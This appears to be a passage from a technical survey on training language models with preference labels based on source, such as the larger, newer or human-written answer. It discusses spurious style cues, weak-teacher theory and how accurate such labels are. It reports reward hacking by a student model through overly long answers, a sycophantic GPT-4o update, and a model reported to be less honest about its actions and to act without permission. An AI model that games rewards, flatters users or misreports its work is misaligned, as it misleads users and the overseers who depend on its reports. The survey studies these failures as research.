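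$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|p_f(c) - p_f(r)\big|.$$

In Curci and colleagues' ideal dataset, every spurious feature has an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. Such a feature can be common, as long as it appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses.

In the worked example, the style mark alone predicts the label with 90% accuracy, and correctness alone predicts it with 60% accuracy. Using both gives at most 91.8%, so a student that has already learned to recognize the mark gains less than two percentage points by also learning which answers are correct.

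Collecting more pairs from the same generators doesn't remove this bias. Random labeling errors tend to cancel, but the difference between two generators' habits stays the same however many pairs are collected. The style mark's measured accuracy would typically fall within about one percentage point of 90% with 1,000 pairs, and within about a tenth of a point with 100,000. The larger dataset only gives the student clearer evidence that the mark predicts the label. Reducing the difference requires different responses, for example from a larger pool of generators.

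A feature can also predict the label within each subject even if it doesn't across the whole dataset. Suppose half the prompts are math problems and half are casual questions. Generator $c$ uses numbered lists in 80% of its math answers and 20% of its casual ones, and $r$ does the opposite. Both use lists in half of their answers overall, so the formula gives an accuracy of 50% for the full dataset. But choosing the response with a list is 80% accurate on math problems, and choosing the one without a list is 80% accurate on casual questions. The student sees the prompt, so it can learn which rule to use for each subject.

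Curci and colleagues prove that the same formula holds within any such domain, with $p_f(c)$ and $p_f(r)$ measured on that domain's prompts. They suspect that many spurious features behave this way, such as the symbols models use to set off a final answer in math. A developer who checks only dataset-wide averages for length or formatting could miss them.

The formula shows how much a cue could help a student predict the label, not whether the student uses it. It also covers only one cue at a time, while several weak cues together can identify the source much more reliably than any one alone.

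### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues studied a simpler problem in which they could prove that a student improves even when it is already better than both its teachers. Each data point $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The correct label is 1 if the inner product of $x$ and a hidden vector $\theta^*$ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The student $\theta_0$ and the teachers $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are vectors that classify points by the same rule.

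A model's accuracy in this setting depends only on the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. The angle is 0° for a perfect model, 36° at 80% accuracy, 54° at 70%, 72° at 60%, and 90° for a model that guesses. The theorem uses the cosines of these angles, written $\alpha_0$ for the student and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the teachers. It assumes only that $\alpha_c$ is larger than $\alpha_r$, which means that $c$ is the stronger teacher.

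Both teachers label each point, and the student learns to make $c$'s label more likely relative to $r$'s. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. On average, training moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

that is, toward the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive however weak the teachers are, so their difference always contains some movement toward the truth. Imitating $c$ alone would eventually pull an 80% accurate student down to $c$'s 70%.

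The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors and can do damage. Let $e_0$ be the part of the student's vector, scaled to length one, that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and let $e_v$ be the corresponding part of $v$. Training improves the student at first if

$$\kappa = \underbrace{(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)}_{\text{useful signal}} - \underbrace{\alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle}_{\text{noise}} > 0.$$

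The useful signal grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The noise term measures how much the teachers' errors overlap with the student's. Training strengthens the student's existing mistakes if the overlap is positive and corrects them if it is negative.

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their overlap is close to zero. Geng and colleagues therefore conclude that most pairs of teachers will help. For an 80% accurate student and randomly drawn teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, they calculate that at least 90% of pairs satisfy the condition when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models have billions of parameters, though these are only loosely comparable to the dimensions in the calculation.

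The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. If the teachers' errors are perpendicular to each other and to the student's, the student in this example would peak at about 80.2% accuracy. If training continued indefinitely, its accuracy would fall toward 57%, below that of either teacher, because $v$ consists mostly of teacher error. Geng and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in training length, at which the student has learned the useful signal but not yet too many of the errors.

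A student can do much better if its two teachers are similar. If both teachers' errors pointed in the same direction, subtracting one teacher from the other would cancel most of the errors, and the student could reach about 87%. This is a theoretical reason to take both generators from one model family, which also makes their sizes easier to compare.

### Are the teachers' errors unrelated to the student's?

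The claim about most teacher pairs depends on drawing teachers at random, but real language models learn from overlapping web text and often from one another's outputs. They also differ systematically. In Geng and colleagues' main Qwen dataset, the chosen responses contain about 30% more distinct two-token sequences than the rejected ones, compared with 1% more in the judged Tülu 3 data.

The theorem can still hold when there is a systematic difference, because its teachers are fixed vectors that already make the same kinds of mistakes every time. The condition fails only if those mistakes overlap too much with the student's. In the example with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, if the teachers' errors are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between $e_0$ and $e_v$ must stay below about 0.16. The cosine between random directions in 2,000 dimensions rarely exceeds 0.05, but a habit that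 the student shares with its teachers could easily produce one above 0.16.

Training weakens a bad habit that the student and both teachers share if the larger teacher has less of it than the smaller one, and strengthens it if the larger teacher has more. For example, if all three tend to make careless arithmetic errors but the larger teacher makes fewer, training pushes the student away from such errors. In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, the larger Qwen model was easier than the smaller one to trick into unsafe answers, and the student became easier to trick as well.

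A more basic gap between the theorem and language models is also that a teacher's response in the theorem is only a 0 or a 1, with no length, formatting or phrasing from which a student could recognize its source. The theorem shows that a student can learn from labels that are often wrong, but it doesn't cover labels that a student can predict from style, which Curci and colleagues' formula does. The two results are compatible, and a single dataset can both point toward better answers and reward a stylistic shortcut.

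*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a pair of generators that failed in practice. The researchers preferred answers from a 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model to those from the 3-billion-parameter version and trained the stronger Qwen3-8B on these preferences. Its score on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, fell by 1.3 points. One small drop on one benchmark isn't enough to identify the cause, and a theorem about most pairs allows for exceptions. The theorem does little to help developers avoid them, because checking its condition requires knowing $\theta^*$, the perfect model that training is supposed to approach.

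## Can a network recognize the source, and does it rely on it?

Networks can identify which model wrote a text, often with more than 95% accuracy. In medical imaging, language processing and robotics, networks have also relied on source cues instead of learning what their developers intended. A language model trained on source-labeled preference data could do the same, but only tests on the trained model can show whether it did and got worse as a result.

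### Identifying the model behind a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model and trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's responses to identify which model wrote a response. It was right on 97.1% of the remaining responses, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only two candidate models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

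Models from one family are harder to tell apart, which matters for the size rule because its two generators often come from the same family. Among four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had only two sizes to tell apart, accuracy ranged from 63.1% (14 and 32 billion) to 85.5% (14 and 72 billion).

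These figures understate how well a student could recognize the source in a preference pair, because the classifier saw one response at a time and preference training compares two. For example, the classifier was right 77.0% of the time when distinguishing the 7-billion-parameter model from the 14-billion one. If its scores for the two models follow independent bell curves of equal width, it would identify the larger model's response in about 85% of pairs.

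Some source cues are very easy to find. A linear classifier using only single words and two-word phrases identified which of the five chat models wrote a response with 85.5% accuracy. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". The first token of a response was enough for about 50% accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also removed or rewrote parts of the responses and trained new classifiers on what was left:

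| What the classifier saw | Accuracy on five chat models |
|---|---|
| The full response | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

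Removing the formatting therefore does little to hide the source. Even a summary gives some indication of it, probably because models differ in what they include. A language model that compared the responses described GPT-4o's as detailed and Claude's as concise. This difference is not clearly spurious, since a good answer needs the right amount of detail.

Other studies found that paraphrasing hides the source better. In *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), classifiers became much worse at attributing texts after a single paraphrase. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) found that research ideas from people and from models became harder to tell apart over several rounds of paraphrasing. The results probably differ partly because the classifiers were trained differently. A classifier trained on original texts relies on marks that a paraphrase may remove, whereas Sun and colleagues trained theirs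 on the paraphrases, so it could learn whatever marks survived. A student trained on paraphrased preference pairs could also learn those marks.

Training one model to copy another doesn't fully hide the source either. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen student on a Qwen teacher's answers, then asked a Llama model which of two answers came from the teacher. Counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, the Llama model was right 65.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 58.1% after. The remaining differences were clearest on technical questions, reworded or otherwise altered prompts, and prompts that tested style and format.

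### Telling human text from machine text

A pipeline that prefers human writing to machine writing gives the student a different cue to find. For *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) collected 12,000 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven models then wrote counterparts on the same topics, using six kinds of prompt. The researchers removed obvious giveaways, such as "Certainly!", bullet points and section titles, and trained a separate detector for each combination of subject, model and prompt.

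The detectors were almost perfect on new texts of the kind they had trained on, but often failed on other kinds. Detectors trained on abstracts were right as little as 57% of the time on news articles, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. Accuracy also fell to 80–89% when the training or test texts came from prompts that included three human examples.

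Xia and colleagues tested whether 80 linguistic features, including verb tense, pronouns and sentence length, could explain the failures. Several were related to how well a detector performed with a new model or prompt, but the important features differed between detectors. For new subjects, no single feature remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. *StyleDecipher* (2025) reports that a detector built around stylistic features performs better on new subjects, so the failures may partly reflect the type of detector.

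A detector's cue can fail on new subjects and still be just as useful to a student, because the student trains on one fixed dataset in which the cue works. Sun and colleagues' classifiers were also much more reliable on new material, identifying four small open models with 88% to 99% accuracy on collections of prompts they hadn't been trained on. This is probably because a model keeps many of its habits across subjects, while the "human" label covers scientists, journalists and shoppers, who write quite differently from one another. A fixed pair of models may therefore give a student a more consistent cue than a mixture of human writers.

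### Why training can favor the easy cue

These classifiers were trained to name the source, so their success shows only that the cue is available. A network trained for another purpose might not use it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains why networks often do use such cues. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In its simplest example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. The training images always show stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network learns the positions and misclassifies a star in a moon's corner.

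One mechanism behind such shortcuts is *gradient starvation*, in which an easy feature lowers the loss so far that the network gets little signal to learn harder ones. If the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's by $m$, the slope of the preference loss has size

$$\left|\frac{d}{dm}\big(-\log \sigma(m)\big)\right| = \sigma(-m).$$

This factor multiplies every change that the pair makes to the network, including any that would help it recognize a correct answer. At the start, $m$ is zero and the factor is 0.5. If the network then learns a style cue that gives the chosen response a lead of five points, the factor falls to 0.0067, and the network learns about correctness from this pair roughly 75 times more slowly than at the start.

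How much this matters depends on how many pairs the cue separates. In the invented example from the theory section, a style mark appears in 90% of one generator's answers and 10% of the other's. Only the chosen response has the mark in 81% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 1%. In the other 18%, both responses have it or neither does, so the mark can't lower the loss on those pairs, and the network can still learn about correctness from them at full speed. If a cue separated every pair, there would be no such pairs to learn from.

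Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) showed this effect in *Gradient Starvation* using points arranged in two interlocking crescents. A network normally learns a curved boundary between the crescents. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied on the points' horizontal position and largely ignored their vertical position.

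### When labels and sources coincided in other fields

Some of the clearest cases come from hospitals. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so knowing the hospital helped a lot in guessing the diagnosis. Networks could also identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

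The researchers measured performance as the probability that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking the images by hospital alone gave 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospital systems but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

That drop could have had other causes, so Zech and colleagues selected training images to make pneumonia either equally common at both sites or ten times as common at one. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original sites. Unequal rates improved its performance at the original sites but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network relied on the source, because the experiment changed only how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis.

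*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines a case even closer to source labeling. Developers had built training sets by taking images of COVID-19 patients from one collection and images of other people from another, so the collection determined the label. Networks trained this way scored above 0.99 on the same measure when tested on images from those collections, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The networks had picked up on details such as text markers near the edges of the images. Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem, because the diagnoses could all be correct.

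Language data can contain similar cues even when the label doesn't name a source. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote a second sentence for each of the three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple classifier trained on the second sentences alone chose the right label 67% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, even though the label depends on both sentences. Words such as "nobody" and "never" often indicated a contradiction.

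The researchers then tested three models that read both sentences. Their accuracy fell from about 85% on the full test set to about 70% on the examples that the simple classifier got wrong. Those examples may also be harder for other reasons, so the cue may not explain the whole drop.

None of these networks relied entirely on the shortcut. The pneumonia network did much better than chance in Indiana, and the language models got most of the harder examples right. A source cue can make a network worse at the intended task without preventing it from learning the task.

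### A robot's discriminator

The closest parallel to source-labeled preference data comes from *adversarial imitation learning*, which trains a robot's control program (the agent) to behave like an expert. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell observations of the expert from observations of the agent. The agent receives more reward when its behavior looks more like the expert's to the discriminator. The discriminator learns only from source labels and has no information about whether the robot completed its task.

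In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images and 100 human demonstrations of each task. One task was to lift a red block, and a fairly standard discriminator worked well. The researchers then added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task, and the agent mostly failed. The discriminator had memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognize a demonstration regardless of what the arm did.

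Two checks support this explanation. The agent did much better when its training episodes started with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer revealed the source. The discriminator also misclassified new expert demonstrations with new block positions as the agent's behavior.

The problem can get worse as the agent improves, because once the agent moves like the expert, the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant differences to tell them apart. Żołna and colleagues simulated the extreme case by giving every expert image a reward of 1 and every agent image a reward of 0, however well the agent performed. On the simple lifting task, agents trained this way scored about half as much as agents trained with their improved method. When the extra blocks were present, they made no real progress.

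That improved method, called TRAIL, gives the discriminator examples in which only irrelevant features can reveal the source. These examples were the first ten images of each episode, taken before the arm had done anything useful. Whenever the discriminator correctly separated the expert's early images from the agent's at least half the time, training reversed its objective on those images, so the discriminator unlearned the features it was using. With the extra blocks present, TRAIL earned about 180 points out of 200, compared with about 30 without this change. It also depended on random changes to the images, such as cropping and changes in brightness, and earned only about 10 points without them.

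*SeMAIL* (2023) removes the irrelevant features instead. Its agent and expert performed the same task in front of different video backgrounds. When the discriminator received information about the whole scene, it estimated almost no chance that the agent was the expert, so the agent got almost no useful reward. When it received only task-relevant information, such as the body of a simulated cheetah, the estimate was close to 50%.

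Both fixes require separating the task from its surroundings. This is harder in text, because the same words convey both an answer's style and its content, and even the opening words can contribute to its quality.

### Discriminators for language models

Since 2025, researchers have used the same approach to distill language models whose developers sell access to the models' text but keep the token probabilities private. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected answers to about 200,000 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a discriminator to score these answers above a student model's answers to the same prompts, so the discriminator was a reward model trained on source labels. They trained the student with reinforcement learning to raise its scores, and kept training the discriminator on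 the student's latest answers.

This method, GAD, improved the students. With GPT-4o scoring the answers, GAD raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.0 to 52.1 on the main test, while supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised it to 50.6. The teacher scored 51.7. Human raters also usually preferred GAD's answers to those of the fine-tuned model. But the Qwen model's average answer grew from 322 tokens to 439, compared with 329 for the teacher. The extra length may have helped its scores, because model judges often give longer answers higher scores.

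Ye and colleagues also tested a discriminator that stopped learning before the student's reinforcement learning began, which is how developers normally use a reward model. After about 300 training steps, the student was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. This is *reward hacking*, because the student raised its score without getting closer to what the score was meant to measure. When the discriminator kept updating, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

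The student's excessively long answers were probably of a kind that was rare in the discriminator's training data and happened to score well. The discriminator probably hadn't learned length as a source cue, because after supervised fine-tuning the students' answers on the main test averaged between 318 and 329 tokens, about the same as the teacher's. Reward models trained on content labels can fail in this way too, and Ye and colleagues didn't test one for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that a student can exploit a source-trained reward model, but not that source labels make this more likely.

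*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that an undertrained discriminator gives noisy rewards that a student can exploit. Its remedies include limiting extreme rewards and updating the discriminator several times for each student update.

A discriminator can usually recognize a student's answers even when the student is trained to fool it. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) found that, averaged over training, a GAD discriminator picked the teacher's answer over the student's latest one 89% of the time. They also proved that the ideal discriminator's score follows the same density-ratio formula as the ideal reward for source-labeled pairs.

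With GAD, the ideal score changes whenever the student does. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced half of the discriminator's training examples with comparisons that used the student's earlier answers. This made the discriminator's accuracy steadier, and the students' average scores from three model judges were 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than with GAD.

A discriminator can recognize the teacher without being able to rank the student's answers, but the student learns only from differences between the scores of its own answers. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that for a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the discriminator's loss on a prompt is lowest when all the student's answers get the same score. The loss therefore doesn't directly train the discriminator to separate good student answers from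 bad ones. In one GAD run, about 8.5% of the groups of answers had scores so close together that a little noise could change their order.

Cui and colleagues added a term to the loss that spreads out the discriminator's scores, then widened the gaps between those scores before updating the student. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate against reference answers on the main test rose from 25.1% to 45.3%. Neither change was meant to improve recognition of the teacher, so the result suggests that a discriminator can identify the source well and still be a poor guide for improving the student.

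*SODA* (2026) returns to ordinary preference data labeled by source. It trains on fixed pairs in which the teacher's answer is marked as preferred to the student's, which avoids the instability and overhead of a changing discriminator.

A discriminator can also learn to judge correctness from source labels alone. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one language model both to answer questions and to act as a critic. The critic reasons about an expert's answer and the model's own, and earns a reward for identifying the expert's. It can also declare a tie for a smaller reward, which keeps training stable when the two answers are equally good.

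One test was a puzzle in which the model must combine four integers to make 24. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 13.7 percentage points higher than one trained with the best alternative that didn't check answers automatically, and almost as high as one trained with such a checker. A critic that responded only to style could hardly have taught the model to solve these puzzles. But the answers are short and easy to check, so correctness may have been the easiest way to recognize the expert. The method also increased the model's win rate against expert poems by 19.1 points, with GPT-5 as the judge. In poetry it is much harder to tell whether the critic learned to recognize good writing or only the expert's style.

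## How often does the favored source give the better answer?

When only one of two models answers correctly, it is usually the stronger one. But how often the weaker model is right instead depends heavily on the task, and newer or larger models have sometimes been worse on honesty and safety.

Two generators' average scores aren't enough to determine how often one gives a better answer than the other to the same question. Suppose a larger model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a smaller one answers 60. If the smaller model is right only where the larger one is too, favoring the larger model picks the correct answer on all 20 questions where just one model is right. But with the same scores, both models might be right on only 40 questions. The larger model would then be the only correct one on 40 questions and the smaller model on 20, so favoring the larger model would pick the wrong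 answer on a third of the questions where just one is right.

Call a pair *separable* if exactly one of its answers is correct. Let $s$ be the share of pairs that are separable, $a$ the share of those on which the label favors the correct answer, and $\Delta$ the gap between the two generators' average accuracies. The favored generator alone is correct on a share $sa$ of all questions and the other alone on $s(1-a)$, so

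$$\Delta = s(2a - 1), \qquad a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2s}.$$

For a given gap, the label is more accurate when fewer pairs are separable. On pairs that aren't separable, the label can't be right or wrong about which answer is correct, although one answer may still be clearer or more complete.

### Larger over smaller

The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' Qwen pairs, but that figure doesn't measure how often people would agree with the rule. The researchers cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human raters about 65% of the time. If the rule's disagreements with GPT-4o were unrelated to GPT-4o's disagreements with people, the rule would match a human rater on about 59% of pairs. This figure is rough because the 65% comes from an older judge and different data.

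Comparing answers with a reference is a firmer test. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* used seven pairs of models, with one larger and one smaller model in each. Some pairs answered the 7,473 math problems in GSM8K's training set. Others used a search tool to answer 8,000 multi-fact questions from MuSiQue. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

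| Models (billions of parameters) | Task | Separable pairs | Label accuracy on those pairs | Only the smaller model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7 and 3 | Search | 21.3% | 88.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 and 1.7 | Search | 19.2% | 89.0% | 2.1% |
| AceSearcher, 7 and 3 | Search | 20.8% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 and 1 | Search | 17.6% | 89.1% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 and 1.5 | Math | 23.6% | 66.3% | 8.0% |
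| Qwen3, 4 and 1.7 | Math | 20.3% | 66.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 and 1 | Math | 18.8% | 66.7% | 6.3% |

The same two Qwen3 models gave labels that were 89.0% accurate on search and 66.8% accurate on math. Most of the difference comes from cases where only the smaller model answered correctly, which were about three times as common on math. This is probably because a weak model rarely finds and combines several facts by luck, whereas either model can make a mistake in simple arithmetic.

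Filtering also made the search labels somewhat more accurate, because the researchers removed badly formatted answers from the larger models but not from the smaller ones. This probably explains little of the difference, since with the Search-R1 models they still had 7,997 pairs from 8,000 questions, and the labels were 88.2% accurate.

About four in five pairs were not separable, and the researchers write that both answers in these pairs were usually wrong. That is plausible for the search questions, but it doesn't fit the math problems. The two Qwen3 models score 78.5% and 68.4% on GSM8K. If a fifth of pairs are separable, both models must be right on about 63% of problems and both wrong on only 16%. So in most of these math pairs, the favored and rejected answers are both correct.

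Size is a much worse guide when the models come from different families. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter student in Geng and colleagues' main experiment, averages 57.2 on their eleven benchmarks, slightly below the 57.5 of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The size rule would favor the Tülu model even on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scores 31.2 and the Qwen model scores 63.1.

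The prompt can also matter more than size. In 2023, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each of their LLaMA generators with Alpaca on 80 questions, showing the answers in both orders. The 7-billion-parameter model won 52 of 160 comparisons when its prompt contained three carefully written example conversations. The 30-billion-parameter model won 39 with five ordinary examples. The two LLaMA models didn't compete directly, but the result suggests that a good prompt can outweigh a fourfold difference in size. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in their ranking by giving the best prompt only to the largest model.

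They also trained a reward model on their labels and tested how well it predicted human choices between two answers. It was right 65.2% of the time when they filtered the labels as described earlier. Without the filter for length and stock phrases, it was right 55.5% of the time, worse than always choosing the longer answer (59.4%).

### Newer over older

Favoring the newer model's answer worked well for the early OpenAI models that Xu and colleagues ranked, because each new model was much stronger than the last. This rule is less reliable when a new version improves some qualities and harms others.

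OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began restoring an earlier version three days later. A rule that favored the newer version would have labeled the worse answer as better in many conversations about personal problems.

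The update had done well on most of OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company believes several changes together caused the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Labels from people who had read the answers may therefore have contributed to the failure.

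In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The age rule would have been right about its ability to complete tasks but wrong about its honesty.

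Testing before release protects outside developers from some bad labels, because they can't collect answers from a model that its maker never releases. A developer that compares successive versions of its own unfinished model doesn't have this protection.

*CDR* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares models at different stages of training, ten built on Llama-3-8B and eleven on Mistral-7B. Some were base models that could only continue text, some had undergone SFT, and others had undergone both SFT and preference training. For each pairing within a family, the researchers scored a response by the logarithm of the density ratio between the stronger and the weaker model, which is the same score that an ideal reward model learns from source-labeled pairs. They tested this score on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which people have verified which response is better. The test measures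 whether the responses that are relatively more likely to come from the stronger model are also the ones people consider better. It doesn't measure how often the stronger model's own answers are better, because the responses came from other sources.

Across 221 pairings, accuracy was about 50% when the two models were similarly well aligned with human preferences, as measured by a separate benchmark, and rose as the gap widened. The number 221 equals $10^2 + 11^2$, which is the total if every model in each family is paired with itself and with every other model in both directions. The result at zero gap may therefore be partly automatic, because a model paired with itself always gives a ratio of one and swapping two models reverses every choice. The increase in accuracy as the gap widens is more informative.

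The results for three stages of one Mistral model show which qualities each stage affected:

| Density ratio | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model over base model | 79.6% | 65.6% | 52.8% | 70.0% |
| DPO model over SFT model | 92.2% | 60.5% | 82.4% | 73.8% |
| DPO model over base model | 89.9% | 65.6% | 62.8% | 71.9% |

Comparing the SFT model with the base model gave almost no information about which response was safer, though it was useful for ordinary chat. Comparing the DPO model with the SFT model was much more informative about safety. Comparing the DPO model with the base model gave a lower safety score than the DPO-SFT comparison, even though these two versions were the furthest apart. The log ratio for this last comparison is exactly the sum of the other two, so it combines a useful safety signal with one that is close to noise. A wider gap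 between versions can therefore make labels less accurate on a particular quality.

Comparing model versions that are too close together also causes problems. Xu, Xu and colleagues examined models from successive rounds of DPO and found that comparing a model with its immediate predecessor generally worked worse than comparing it with the base or SFT model.

Used as an ordinary judge, the stronger model, Mistral DPO, was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, but its density ratio against the SFT model was right 77.2% of the time. Adding instructions about safe behavior to the prompt before calculating the ratio raised its accuracy on safety from 82.4% to 91.0%.

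They then used these ratios to choose among 32 answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had generated for each prompt, and trained the model on the resulting preference pairs. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.9% with the DPO-over-SFT ratio, but only to 23.3% with the SFT-over-base ratio. Knowing which version was later was therefore not enough, because the later stage also had to have improved what the developer wanted to teach. A strong conventional reward model raised the win rate to 55.2%.

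### Human over machine

Human writers vary in quality. A specialist may spend an hour on an answer and a crowdworker two minutes, so the human rule's accuracy depends on who wrote the text and which model's answer it is compared with.

The gap can also reverse as models improve. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the favored source is a group of human writers who answer 60 questions correctly, and the model gets 80 right. The gap is now negative, and the label is right on at most a third of the separable pairs. A rule that was sound when models were weak can become worse than random labeling even if the human answers don't change.

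Signs of such a reversal appeared in 2023. Kim and colleagues compared assistants trained on human-written answers with those trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Each assistant had to identify the more helpful, harmless or honest of two responses. Dolly-v2, trained on 15,000 human-written examples, was right 52.0% of the time. Alpaca, trained on InstructGPT's answers, was right 62.9% of the time, and Vicuna, trained on conversations with ChatGPT, was right 74.7% of the time. All three had about 7 billion parameters.

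This evidence is indirect because the scores are for the trained assistants, not the answers they learned from. Dolly-v2 also started from a different base model, which could explain its lower score. Alpaca and Vicuna started from the same LLaMA model, so the gap between their scores is better evidence that the source of the answers mattered, although their training prompts also differed.

If Lambert is right that strong models now write better training answers than most people, preferring human-written answers is wrong for much ordinary instruction data, though perhaps not for the hardest reasoning problems. OpenAI fine-tunes its chat models on ideal responses from both people and existing models, which suggests it doesn't treat either source as better in every case. Human authorship remains a reliable label when the developer wants a record of how people write or what they believe, since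 even a well-written machine imitation would not serve that purpose.

### Which qualities does the order track?

Developers usually rank models by their overall performance, but a model with a higher average isn't better at everything. Geng and colleagues' scores for three Qwen 2.5 models show how uneven the differences can be:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
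|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 39.2 | 66.2 | 77.7 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 28.8 | 44.2 | 64.0 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 46.2 | 59.7 | 69.5 |
| PopQA | Facts, many about obscure subjects | 10.1 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 45.4 | 46.5 | 57.2 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a passage | 25.3 | 14.1 | 31.5 |

Model size is a good predictor of performance on math, instruction following and academic knowledge. It is a poor predictor of knowledge of obscure facts for the two larger models, the pair Geng and colleagues used for their main dataset, because they score almost the same on PopQA. On DROP, the smallest model beats the middle one by 11 points. A label that favored the middle model would be wrong more often than right on the separable DROP questions, even though that model has the higher average.

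Truthfulness on such benchmarks is different from *calibration*, which means expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports. Kim and colleagues compared their assistant before and after reinforcement learning and found a possible conflict between the two. The later version scored higher on TruthfulQA (38.0 against 31.5), helpfulness and harmlessness, but lower on honesty (62.3 against 65.6), which they describe as related to expressing uncertainty. The test of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty has only 221 questions, so a few answers could account for the drop. Still, being larger or newer is not good evidence that a model is better calibrated, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a more capable model can also report its own actions less honestly.

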